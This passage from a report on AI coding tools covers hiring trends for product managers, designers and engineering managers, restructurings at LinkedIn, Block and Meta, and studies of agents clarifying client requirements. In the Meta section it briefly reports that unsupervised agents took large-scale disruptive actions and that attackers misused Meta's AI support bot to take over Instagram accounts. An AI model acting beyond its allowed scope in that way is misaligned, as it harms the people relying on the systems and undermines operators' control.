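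## Hiring of managers and designers since AI coding tools arrived

Since 2019, the largest technology companies have cut their hiring of designers and product managers much more than their hiring of engineers. This counts against the prediction that people who can say what to build will be in short supply. But technology companies were advertising more product management jobs in early 2026 than at any time since 2022. Hiring trends have also differed among product managers, engineering managers and designers.

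### Job openings for product managers and designers

Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the product job market in early 2026*, used data from the job site TrueUp to count openings in March 2026 at more than 9,000 technology companies and start-ups worldwide. There were about 7,300 openings for product managers, 75% above the low of early 2023, and over 67,000 for engineers. There were about 5,700 for designers, a number that had hardly changed since early 2023. Companies advertised more jobs for designers than for product managers until mid-2023, but by March 2026 they were advertising 1.27 product management jobs for every design job.

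*What the data tells us about tech and PM lay offs* (2026), an article from Mind the Product, a community for product managers, reports that engineering openings rose 78%, practically the same as openings for product managers. Technology companies still advertise about nine engineering jobs for each product management job, far from the one-to-one teams that Ng described. If deciding what to build had become the bottleneck, openings for product managers should have grown faster than openings for engineers, so a general revival in hiring would explain the rise better.

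Most product manager openings are for experienced people. TrueUp's *Product Manager Job Report* (2026) lists 7,128 openings in April, of which 63% were at senior level or above and 2% were internships. The rest are entry-level and mid-level jobs counted together, so it is hard to tell how many a beginner could apply for.

The design figure depends heavily on what counts as a design job. An early preview of TrueUp's *Design Job Report* (2026) gives 2,542 openings for April, less than half the number Rachitsky published a few weeks earlier. Design openings are unlikely to have halved in a month, so TrueUp probably used a narrower definition. By the lower count, companies advertised 2.8 product management jobs for every design job.

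TrueUp's data are more reliable for the trend in design openings than for their number. *State of the design job market in 2025* (Taylor and Avani, 2025) reported 4,909 openings in that data, at just over 8,000 companies. The later figure of 5,700 is 16% higher, but by March TrueUp was tracking roughly an eighth more companies, which could account for most of the rise. "Flat" therefore seems a fair description of the trend.

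### People hired and people employed

The number of job openings can rise without any increase in hiring if jobs take longer to fill. Suppose companies hire 100 product managers a month and take two months to fill each job. About 200 jobs are open on any given day. If filling each job takes three and a half months instead, about 350 are open, or 75% more, while companies still hire 100 people a month.

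Hiring seems to have slowed for some employers. For *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3*, Orosz (2026) spoke to more than 50 hiring managers and job seekers. One employer received about 1,000 applications a day, of which perhaps two were relevant, and others had left senior jobs open for months. Most of these people were talking about engineering jobs, and their accounts can't show how much of the rise in product management openings comes from slow hiring. But jobs that take longer to fill stay listed longer, so 75% more openings may not mean 75% more jobs.

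Rachitsky's count also leaves out consulting agencies and companies outside technology. If Levie is right that marketing, legal and accounting departments will start building software, the product managers and designers they hire won't appear in the count.

SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm, counted new hires in its own career database. It compared recent hiring with 2019 at 12 large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and at young start-ups backed by leading investors.

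| People hired, compared with 2019 | 12 large technology companies | Early-stage start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | −11% | +7% |
| Product managers | −39% | +2% |
| Designers | −48% | −22% |

Start-ups hire about as many product managers as they did in 2019, so the large fall occurred only at big companies. Each product manager there now supports 22% more engineers than in 2019, the opposite of the trend Ng reported. Designers have lost ground at both kinds of company. These figures suit SignalFire's advice to founders, which is to merge design, prototyping and coding screens into "product builder" roles. But SignalFire has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difference between product managers and designers.

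In June 2026, American technology companies employed 28% fewer product managers than at the 2022 peak, according to figures from Live Data Technologies in Mind the Product's article. The largest declines were near the top, at 38% for vice presidents of product and 35% for directors. Senior product managers with no direct reports had the smallest decline, at 21%. Product management has therefore been losing its own layers of management, as Dorsey and Botha would expect.

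Even so, there are probably more product management roles than before the pandemic. Mind the Product also cites surveys showing a 145% rise in these roles since 2019. If that is the rise to the 2022 peak, a 28% fall from the peak still leaves 76% more roles than in 2019 (2.45 × 0.72 = 1.76). If it already includes the fall, the increase is the full 145%.

AI is unlikely to have started the decline. Openings for product managers hit bottom in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared and long before an agent could build a feature from a specification. Openings recovered while the tools improved. AI could be one reason companies haven't rebuilt their product teams to the old size, but another is that they had hired too many people when interest rates were low.

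### Engineering managers and Gartner's forecast

SignalFire finds that each engineering manager supervises about 12 engineers at large companies, 14% more than in 2019, and about 15 at early-stage start-ups, 34% more. With teams of that size, the same number of engineers would have 12% fewer managers than in 2019 at large companies and 25% fewer at start-ups.

In October 2024 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2024) predicted that through 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure, "eliminating more than half of current middle management positions". Gartner expected AI to take over scheduling, reporting and performance monitoring, so that each remaining manager could supervise more people. It also warned that junior staff might lose their mentors.

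A company that removes half its managers and keeps everyone else has to double the size of its teams. SignalFire's averages are far below a doubling, but a minority of companies could still have made cuts that deep. If all companies were the same size, and a fifth of them removed half their managers while the rest changed nothing, the average team would grow by only 11%.

Asking about individual organisations is a better way to check Gartner's forecast. LeadDev's *Engineering Leadership Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 600 people in engineering leadership, of whom 22% reported a fall in the number of managers and 19% a rise. Of those who reported a fall, 65% said it had significantly affected middle management, which is about 14% of all respondents. Gartner's forecast covers a little over two years. If a different 14% had made similar cuts the year before, 28% would have cut middle management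 significantly. For the forecast to come true, about seven in ten of that 28% would have to have used AI to remove more than half of their middle managers.

That is very unlikely. LeadDev's respondents also work in engineering, where more than half of organisations have already adopted AI coding tools widely, so the survey is, if anything, more likely to show an effect from those tools. It is weaker evidence about banks or hospitals, and several respondents may work for the same company.

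In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, 41% of employees said their companies had reduced management layers, according to Fast Company's *AI and the death (and rebirth) of middle management*. This seems to support Gartner only weakly, because the question was not about AI and a company can remove a layer while keeping most of its managers. The figure also counts employees, not companies, so a flattened company with 100,000 staff counts as much as a thousand flattened companies with 100 staff each. *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed* (Slack-Jorgensen, May 2025) reported that middle managers still made up a growing share of the American workforce.

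Although there are fewer management jobs, several of the American employers Orosz interviewed had trouble finding good engineering managers. One team had searched for three months with barely any suitable applicants. Senior engineering leaders, meanwhile, told him they couldn't find jobs. Employers may now want a different kind of manager from the ones looking for work. One technology chief in San Francisco wanted people who could cope with constant change, which is hard to judge from a CV.

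### Whether coding tools reduce coordination

An early study suggests one way coding tools could reduce managers' work. In *Generative AI and Distributed Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied people who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Besides writing code, maintainers sort through bug reports, review other people's contributions and discuss the project's direction. Many find that these other tasks leave too little time for coding.

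In 2022 GitHub began giving free access to Copilot to the maintainers of its top projects, which it chose using an internal ranking with a cut-off. Nobody outside the company knew the ranking, so maintainers could not manipulate it to qualify. Those just above and just below the cut-off should therefore be similar apart from the free access. The researchers used this comparison on 187,489 maintainers, whom they followed weekly from July 2022 to July 2024.

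Maintainers with free access to Copilot spent a larger share of their activity on coding (up 5.4 percentage points) and a smaller share on project management (down 10 points), according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research summary, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025). Most of the fall in project management came from solving fewer problems with other people. Less skilled maintainers changed more than highly skilled ones. Presumably maintainers could now get answers from Copilot instead of asking other developers for help.

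In Farach's model, managers can lead larger teams when fewer routine questions reach them, because each person takes up less of their time. The MIT summary similarly concludes that generative AI could flatten hierarchies. The study itself can't establish this, because the maintainers it covers are often volunteers without managers. "Project management" in the study means tasks such as answering other developers' questions, and has little to do with choosing which product to build. The figures are also shares of each maintainer's work, so they would fall for a maintainer who coordinated as much as before but did more of everything else.

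The evidence is also early, because the study used a version of Copilot built on the GPT-3 series. An agent that builds a whole feature might cut the number of questions much further, or it might produce so many changes that maintainers have more to review than before.

The jobs of engineer and engineering manager seem to be partly merging, with managers coding more without coordinating any less. In LeadDev's survey, 37% of respondents said they did more hands-on technical work than a year earlier, up from 25% in 2025. The increase included both managers of engineers and managers of managers. But 60% also spent more time communicating with their teams, customers and others, and 45% worked longer hours. Almost a third of those in management were considering a return to a job without direct reports, compared with 24% a year before.

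### Freelance design after image generators

Changes in demand appear sooner on freelance marketplaces than on payrolls, because clients can stop posting jobs at any time. Tools that generate images from written descriptions became widely available in 2022, so researchers have had time to measure what followed.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises two of these studies. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in artistic professions, including high-quality ones, lost work and earnings after image generators appeared. Demirci and colleagues found that job postings for image creation fell by 17%.

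By contrast, *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) finds practically no change in the number of image-related freelance jobs posted after image generators arrived, compared with other kinds of freelance jobs (an estimate of −0.002). The paper suggests that the early tools were not yet powerful or general enough to affect a wide range of jobs. Its estimate for completed transactions is much larger, at −0.15, so clients may have kept posting jobs but filled fewer of them. Together, the studies make some loss of freelance illustration work likely, but its size is uncertain.

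In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), ten of the eleven Bangladeshi freelancers who worked in design and media used AI tools. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer and video editor, said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI can make one in at most 15 minutes. Even compared with three eight-hour days, that is nearly a hundred times faster. Clients would have to order about a hundred times as many logos to keep designers equally busy, but a business rarely needs more than one.

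Software designers have to work out how users will react to a product, which is quite different from making logos and illustrations. The Upwork category closest to their work is web and mobile design. Chin and colleagues report that between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its share of all postings fell by 0.68 percentage points, or about an eighth, to 5.16%. Art and illustration lost a similar proportion of its share, while graphic and presentation design hardly changed. Video and animation grew by 1.38 points to almost 10%, so clients haven't turned away from visual work in general.

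In the same figures, design's share of postings fell but development's did not. Web development lost 1.98 points and mobile development gained 2.27, so together they rose slightly. Clients were still asking freelancers to build websites and apps, but less often to design them. These are shares of postings, not numbers of jobs, and a client may now expect the developer to handle the design as part of the same project.

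### Why design hiring has lagged

Rachitsky guesses that engineers with AI move so quickly that there is less opportunity, and less desire, to involve designers in the usual way. A team that can build three working versions of the bill-splitting page in a day may not want to wait a week for a designer to test sketches with customers. But Rachitsky also points out that one would expect the opposite, since good design should help a product stand out when so many compete for attention.

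Openings for engineers and product managers began to recover in 2024, but openings for designers did not. Coding agents became mainstream only in 2025. Assistants like Copilot already existed in 2024, but their effect on delivery was too small to push designers out of the process. Fast engineering therefore probably did not cause this gap, though it may have helped keep design hiring low since 2025.

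Cost-cutting is one possible explanation for the weak hiring of designers. The blog post *What I'm Seeing in UX Leadership Right Now* quotes a 2026 report by Nielsen Norman Group, a design research consultancy, which calls the claim that AI could replace designers untrue but "convenient in a cost-cutting environment". Cost-cutting helps to explain the job cuts, but not why employers went back to hiring product managers, whom they had also cut, without increasing design hiring.

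AI may also have taken over part of the designer's own work. The same post says that AI now does the tasks on which junior designers used to spend their first year, such as drawing rough page layouts and assembling screens from standard components. Mediabistro's *The design job market is healing kind of* adds that design tools have become more standardised, so a tidy interface no longer sets a designer apart. SignalFire's figures show that front-end engineers, who write the code for what users see, have lost about a quarter of their share of engineering jobs since ChatGPT's launch, the steepest fall of any engineering speciality. It seems likely that producing ordinary screens now takes less work, for both designers and engineers. If companies were only skipping the design process, they would need front-end engineers as much as ever.

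SignalFire's comparison of companies also gives reason to doubt Rachitsky's theory. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading AI developers have about the same proportion of designers as the large technology companies. If agents made designers unnecessary, these AI developers should have found out first, because they have the fastest engineers.

Some sources give a much more positive picture of design hiring. Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026) reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose 8% between September 2025 and April 2026. Public Sector Network's *Why demand for designers is on the rise*, a reprint of a Figma article, cites an estimate by the investor Designer Fund that design postings at its portfolio companies rose about 60% in 2025. Adobe and Figma sell software to designers, and Designer Fund chooses companies that care about design.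 "Creative professionals" is also a much broader category than software designers.

Whether less hiring reduces the number of working designers depends on how many leave. SignalFire puts yearly departures at about 13% for designers and 9% for engineers. At those rates, a hypothetical company with 1,000 of each would lose 130 designers and 90 engineers a year. If it hired 200 of each in 2019 and its hiring has since changed like that of the large companies, it would now hire 104 designers and 178 engineers a year. Its design staff would shrink by 26 a year, even without layoffs, while its engineering staff would grow by 88.

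Some of the missing design jobs may have moved into engineering. A technical lead at a young start-up in Los Angeles told Orosz that it was hard to find people with a decent eye for design who could also build a whole product. TrueUp would probably count that job as an engineering opening, even though it calls for design skill.

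## What happened at companies that cut or merged the roles

Three large technology companies have reorganised product work around AI. LinkedIn began merging the engineer, manager and designer roles in 2025. Block dismissed more than 4,000 people in one round in February 2026. Meta considered even deeper cuts to some of its teams, then made some of the cuts and cancelled the rest.

### LinkedIn's full-stack builders

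LinkedIn scrapped its associate product manager programme for beginners and started one for "associate product builders" in January 2026. The job advert, LinkedIn's *Associate Product Builder (APB)*, describes a two-year position that is "a blend between Product Manager, Designer and Engineer". Applicants submitted a working product instead of a résumé, according to the podcast Supra Insider. *Why LinkedIn is turning PMs into AI-powered "full stack builders"*, in Lenny's Newsletter, reports that the company also created a "full-stack builder" title with its own career ladder, so that staff from any department can take a product from idea to launch. Satya Nadella, who runs LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, describes the new role as four roles combined.

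Tomer Cohen, the chief product officer who started the change at LinkedIn, objected mainly to the company's process. Miro's *The full-stack builder and the new shape of the product organization* recounts the explanation he gave at a conference. To vet a single idea, LinkedIn's staff worked through 15 to 20 sources of information, and each specification then needed separate design, privacy and security reviews. The company hired people for these extra steps until its organisation chart was as complicated as its process. In his example, a routine bug fix went from the product manager to a designer, into a specification, back to the product manager, then to an engineer and into testing. Now the designer can write and release the fix.

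Bug fixes are the best case for merging roles, because the work is small and hand-offs take nearly all the time. Privacy and security reviews are harder to absorb into one job. They exist because a product can harm people in ways its makers overlook, and a builder who does the reviews alone is checking their own work. Cohen's answer is to build specialised agents that criticise ideas and look for vulnerabilities. He also says off-the-shelf AI tools never work on a large company's code without customisation, so a company like LinkedIn has to pay to customise its tools before its designers can fix bugs.

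The best-documented result so far is small. Product Tapas, a newsletter, describes a user researcher who learned the necessary skills with LinkedIn's AI tools and moved into an open product manager job. She benefited, but her new job was one of the specialist jobs that the programme combines. Cohen reports that the company's top performers adopted the tools fastest, which fits Andreessen's prediction that people who are already good at one of the jobs will make the best builders.

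Cohen has since left LinkedIn. At the conference he asked how many people had seen AI produce real revenue or value for customers, and told them that most were still waiting. It is too early to judge the training, because the first associate builders will finish their two years at about the start of 2028. If the program divides the time equally, they will spend eight months on each of three trades. That is not long, but LinkedIn is training beginners, which many employers now have little reason to do.

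### Block's single large cut

Press reports put Block's cut at 40% or nearly half. Digital Transactions (2026) reports that the company announced a cut of more than 40%, from over 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. Block had fewer than 11,000 employees in late November 2025, and a fall from 11,000 to 6,000 would be 45%. The true figure is therefore between 40 and 45%, and "nearly half" is a generous rounding. Block dismissed recruiters as well as engineers, so the total isn't the number of intermediate roles cut.

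Jack Dorsey told staff that the business was strong and that AI tools, together with "smaller and flatter teams", had changed how to run a company, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dorsey's Block to Cut Over 4,000 Jobs, Citing AI Driven Shift*. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), a December article, says his reason for the layoffs was that the chain of command slowed down information. He and Botha made the same case against managers who relay information.

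Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, said in an interview (Estrada, 2026, *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*) that AI tools had raised productivity per engineer by 40% since September 2025. She said a risk model that used to take a full quarter to build had taken a fraction of that time. A 40% gain lets 71 engineers do the work of 100, which would justify cutting 29%. After Block's 40% cut, each remaining person has to do two-thirds more to keep output the same. Block must have expected the tools to keep improving, decided that some of the work wasn't worth doing, or both.

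Ahuja's reply to people who think Block had simply hired too many staff was "Look at the data." Gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while the company grew to around 13,000 people. It reached $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and she expected about $2 million in 2026. These figures don't answer the objection, because much of the increase expected in 2026 comes from having fewer employees. Block was forecasting 18% growth in gross profit that year, which would have raised gross profit per employee to only about $1.2 million without the cuts. The rest of the increase would be just as large if the 4,000 people dismissed had had nothing to do.

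A good deal of evidence suggests that Block had reasons besides AI to cut jobs. Dorsey admitted that it over-hired during the pandemic, partly because Square, its business for merchants, and Cash App had separate organisations. He said the company corrected this in 2024 and that over-hiring alone "misses all the complexity" of a firm that had expanded into lending and banking. However, Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. On 7 February 2026, less than three weeks before the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that up to a tenth of the staff might lose their jobs during performance reviews. The shares rose almost 20% after the February 2026 cut.

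Dorsey and Ahuja also describe the decision differently. Ahuja called it part of "a two-year journey" and "not an overnight decision", while Dorsey said in a later Fortune article (2026) that the company went from exploring the idea to carrying it out within three weeks. Both could be true if Block spent two years adopting AI and three weeks choosing whom to dismiss, but three weeks is little time to find out which work agents can take over in a company of 10,000.

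### Block's results since the cut

Block's adjusted operating income rose from $480 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $923 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Shaju and Srivastava (2026) in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*. Gross profit rose 22%.

The cut explains only part of the $443 million increase. Block expects the cut to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter, so even the full saving would account for about half of the increase. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the increase almost entirely to Cash App's lending, which grew 40% to $19 billion of new consumer loans in the quarter. More lending also brings more defaults, and Block's losses on loans and payments rose 65.6%, to $602 million.

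Block's spending on product development fell 11%, to $636 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). The outlet takes this and the growth in gross profit as a sign that AI is making up for the lost staff. But 11% is a small drop for a company that dismissed over 40% of its people. Perhaps Block cut its product teams less than other departments, or spent part of the saving on AI and on higher pay for those who stayed. The drop is about $79 million, less than a fifth of the rise in operating income.

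It is harder to tell whether the smaller company builds as much as the old one did. Dorsey says it builds more, and Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, reports his claim that Block now develops and ships products faster and that other businesses can do the same. He has something to gain if they try, because Block has since launched Builderlab, a platform on which a company's staff and AI agents work together. Good sales seven months after a layoff are weak evidence either way, because the larger staff built most of the products on sale. Block forecasts 15% growth in gross profit for 2027, which will depend more on what the smaller teams have built.

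Dorsey had told staff he preferred one large cut because repeated rounds are "destructive to morale, to focus and to the trust" of customers and shareholders. On 4 November 2026 Block told more employees they were losing their jobs, according to *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* on Baller Alert, an entertainment site that relays reporting by Business Insider. The number is not public. In the message, Block named customer operations, risk operations and the teams that produce training material, and mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI specifically. These are mostly support jobs rather than the roles that turn an idea into a product. Still, the second round suggests the first did not settle how many people Block needs.

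### Meta's Project OT

In January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior staff met at his compound in Hawaii and drew up a plan for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of Meta employees, with smaller groups of people supervising it. They called it Project OT, for Organisation Transformation. Katie Paul revealed the plan in a Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), based on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. Executives explored shrinking many teams by up to 60% through layoffs, transfers and unfilled vacancies. The cuts would come in two waves, in May and November, and a human-resources executive expected the layoffs to match or exceed the roughly 25% that Meta had cut three years before.

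Meta piloted five small teams, or pods, each with two or three engineers and a designer, according to TechSpot. The pods built prototypes in four-week bursts instead of following six-month plans. TechSpot mentions no product manager in them. An internal "AI-Native Playbook" then proposed replacing teams of 10 to 20 specialists with pods of three to five people, all with the title "builder".

The playbook would also have removed layers of middle management. A unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people, and the leader of each pod would run the daily work without formal authority. By June at least 11 units had adopted pods. One pod leader complained of getting no manager training and no "access to ratings & manager tools". Judging by that complaint, some management work remained and fell to people without the title, training or tools to do it.

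Late on 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave of layoffs. The next day Meta dismissed about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. It also moved 7,000 into AI work that week, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Together, the dismissals and transfers affected nearly a fifth of the company.

Meta confirmed to Reuters that Project OT existed. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* gives the most detailed account of its reply. Meta described a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priorities such as producing training data for AI. It said it never intended to cut 60% of the whole company. According to Meta, the 60% figure applied to scenarios for certain teams, with several major units excluded, and the scenarios always included moving people to other work instead of dismissing them. The transfer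 of 7,000 people supports that last point. Meta declined to name the teams that would have shrunk by 60%.

### Why Meta stopped

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed course. Several later articles, including The Next Web's, give the disappointing technology as the reason, which goes beyond what Reuters found. By May staff were in open revolt, internal data suggested that agents were falling short, and some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its spending, any of which might have been enough to change his mind.

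In June, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, reported that code changes to the company's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while new or improved features that reached users had risen 36%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between code changes and releases on GitHub. The two Meta figures measure different kinds of work, so some of the extra code may have improved systems that users never see.

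A 36% rise in features is still large for a company of that size. If agents caused all of it and the number of staff had not changed, Meta could have produced the previous year's features with 26% fewer people. That is well below 60%, but more than the 10% of its staff that it dismissed.

Meta might not have been able to keep its services running, though. Major technical and security incidents rose 40% in a year, and the time staff spent on them rose 70%, so the average incident took up about a fifth more staff time. According to an internal post in April, agents without enough supervision were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". In June hackers used Meta's new AI support bot to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's dormant account.

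Meta's infrastructure and product teams also lost 20 to 30% of their engineers to AI training work at about the time of the layoffs, according to Klaric (2026) in the engineering newsletter *The Pulse*. Some teams shrank by 30 to 40% and struggled, and they missed colleagues who knew how particular systems worked. Meta moved those engineers because it wanted training data, whether or not an agent could do their old work. The teams' problems therefore show what happens when a company removes people abruptly, and only partly what happens when agents replace them. However, the warnings about reliability began in March, before most of the departures.

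Money is another possible motive for the cuts that went ahead. In March SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026) cited an earlier Reuters report that the layoffs would help offset the cost of AI infrastructure. Meta plans to spend at least $130 billion on that infrastructure this year. Even if each of the 8,000 people cost $500,000 a year, dismissing them would save only $4 billion a year, about 3% of that spending. The layoffs could still help Meta by reassuring investors.

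The plan also damaged Meta itself. The company had installed software on American employees' computers that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents, and many staff concluded that they were training their replacements. The share of favourable answers in its staff survey fell from 74% to 55%. Meta later paused the tracking and let some of the reassigned engineers return to their old teams.

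Zuckerberg told staff in July that agents had not "accelerated in the way that we expected" over the previous four months, and that he expected the benefits within three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027. He may have been too pessimistic about the pace, because OpenAI's estimates of its agents' success at research tasks rose sharply between March and October. He has promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, but that does not rule out cuts to single teams now or larger ones next year.

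### Rehiring

Block laid off 4,000 people and rehired about four of them within a few weeks, in engineering, recruiting and other departments, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). One of them said that Block's leaders had blamed a "clerical error" for the layoff. Rehiring can be a sign that a company still needs people it dismissed because of AI, but these rehires are weak evidence of that, because they were only about 0.1% of those laid off and at least one may have corrected a clerical error.

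A low rate of rehiring dismissed staff is weak evidence that the cut was right, because many of them have other jobs after a few months, and a company that needs an engineer can hire a different one. Ahuja said in March that Block had no fixed cap on headcount and would keep hiring, particularly in sales and AI-focused engineering. If Block has 7,000 staff in 2028, it might have undone part of the cut without rehiring anybody, or it might have grown. The new employees' job titles would help show which had happened.

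### Firms that never created the roles

Meta's executives got some of their ideas from start-ups in Asia that had organised around AI from the beginning. Such start-ups never hired a separate person for each role, so they have nobody to dismiss. The best-known Western example is probably Lovable, which sells a tool that builds apps from plain-language descriptions. According to the title of an interview in Lenny's Newsletter, Lovable reached $10 million in annual recurring revenue in 60 days with 15 people.

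Lovable's annual recurring revenue came to about $670,000 per person, less than the $1 million of gross profit per employee that Block earned with over 10,000 staff. The comparison is rough, because recurring revenue projects current subscriptions over a year and Lovable was only two months into its growth. But it suggests that Lovable stood out for how fast it grew, and that a small company does not automatically earn more per person than a large one.

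Lovable is also an odd model for Meta or LinkedIn to copy. It didn't have old code that ready-made AI tools couldn't handle, or billions of existing users whose service it had to keep running, and it was selling to would-be builders during a boom. People also hear about the start-up that reached $10 million with 15 staff, but seldom about start-ups of that size that have no customers.

In a one-person firm, one person does every role, but this isn't new. Twenty years ago, a freelance web developer also found the clients, decided what to build, designed the pages and wrote the code. The US Census Bureau counts businesses without paid employees every year, but the total includes hairdressers and taxi drivers, so a rise in it would be weak evidence about software. A more useful figure would be the number of people working alone who now earn what used to take a team. Marco Pérez's two small apps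 are not evidence that one person can take a team's customers.

A one-person firm depends on people at other companies to turn an idea into a product. If the owner of a small online shop uses an outside service to take card payments, that service's product managers, engineers and testers have already done much of the work on the checkout. Their roles still exist at the supplier, which spreads the cost over many customers.

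Zuckerberg predicts in a recent essay that there will be plenty of jobs but that "company sizes may shrink". Smaller companies could still employ as many people in total if there were more of them. But there may well be fewer jobs for specialists, because a firm of five can rarely keep a designer busy all week. SignalFire's hiring figures for early-stage start-ups fit this pattern for designers but not for product managers.

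## Whether AI can work out what to build

A firm of five still has to decide what to build. The argument that cheaper software raises demand for people to work out what it should do assumes that they will keep doing this better than AI. If agents become as good at it, companies could build far more software than they do now without hiring anyone extra for that work.

Agents already do some of the work of deciding what to build. It is harder to tell how well they do it, because records of people using agents show who made each decision but not whether the person or the agent would have made it better.

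### What people bring to a coding agent

In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. If a shop owner types "let friends split the bill equally, and cancel after 24 hours", that counts as two planning decisions by the owner, even if Claude would have suggested the same rules.

Claude worked longer between instructions when people left more decisions to it. It took about eight actions per instruction when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the roughly 250,000 conversations that three independent research groups analysed.

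The AI model that read Anthropic's transcripts also rated each person's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Expertise here means knowledge of the task at hand, regardless of job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a novice, while an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce counts as an expert. The model based its ratings on how precisely people framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them.

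Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the person had apparently done what they set out to do and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the person's own confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33%. Counting partial successes, the figures were 77% for novices and 91 to 92% for the others. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, against 5 to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons hold the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject and the month constant.

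Part of the link between expertise and success comes from how they are measured. A person who tells Claude to run the tests gets a higher expertise rating, because the rating considers what people ask Claude to check, and passing tests then count as evidence of success. However, novices also do worse on partial success, which doesn't require that evidence, so the link is probably real but somewhat weaker than the figures for verified success suggest.

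The consultancy Thoughtworks points out that the three signals measure the ability to state a problem precisely enough for somebody else to act on it, which is narrower than knowledge. That ability is very close to translation, so the study suggests that people who translate well get more out of an agent, as Brooks and Dijkstra would have expected. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, though, and experts do only a little better than people with a working knowledge of the task. The shop's owner probably has a working knowledge of group gifts and so might do almost as well as an expert product manager, which could make it harder for the product manager to earn a living from that skill.

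A background in software made little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Managers may be good at directing an agent because they are used to directing people. Anthropic also suggests that managers are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for, which the model counts as evidence of success.

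These occupational figures are raw shares, so they count a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses the same as an engineer's change to a payment system. Some of the managers who use Claude Code may also be former engineers, like Cherny's own manager. Anthropic sees only the transcripts and doesn't know whether anybody used the software afterwards. The company also stands to sell more if people in any profession can use the tool almost as well as a programmer.

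### Asking a client what they want

A more direct way to test translation is to give an agent a vague request and see whether it finds out what the client meant. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Clar* with 100 software jobs from Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent started from an incomplete request and could ask as many questions as it liked of a simulated client, another AI model that had the complete requirements. It then had to build the software without further help, and it passed a job only if the software passed every acceptance test.

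GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67 of the 100 jobs, and Claude Opus 5 passed 63. For two weaker models, Li and colleagues also measured results when the agent asked no questions and when it had the complete requirements from the start.

| Model | Jobs passed with no questions | Jobs passed after questioning the client | Jobs passed with complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
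| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 jobs after questioning the client and 25 when given complete requirements. About half of its failures after questioning therefore came from not finding out or not understanding what the client wanted, and the rest from building the software badly. The split is about the same for GLM-5.3 Flash. The first column probably exaggerates how badly agents guess, because the tests expect particular inputs and outputs, and an agent that can't ask will often choose different ones.

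The simulated client is much easier to work for than a real one. It has an answer to every question and never changes its mind, and another AI model checks each reply for accuracy before the agent receives it. The shop's real owner may well not know who gets the refund when one friend returns the jumper, and may ask what other shops do. In the real Upwork conversations, clients who revealed requirements after the first request revealed about 69% of them in the first quarter of the exchange and the rest later, perhaps after seeing some of the work. GPT-6 Astra also helped extract the requirements and write the tests, which could have favoured it, although two human reviewers checked the tasks.

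Choosing which questions to ask takes skill. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents sometimes silently adopt one plausible reading of a vague request, and at other times ask about things the request already covers. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that, on vague software tasks, results often level off or get worse as an agent asks more questions, because irrelevant answers get in the way. Questions also take up the client's time. An owner who answers forty questions about refunds has done much of the work of writing the refund policy, and might prefer to pay a product manager to do it.

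Agents can also misunderstand a requirement after the client has fully explained it. When Li and colleagues tested what the agents had understood in SWE-Clar, the nine models got 3 to 6% of these requirements wrong.

### Building to a written requirement

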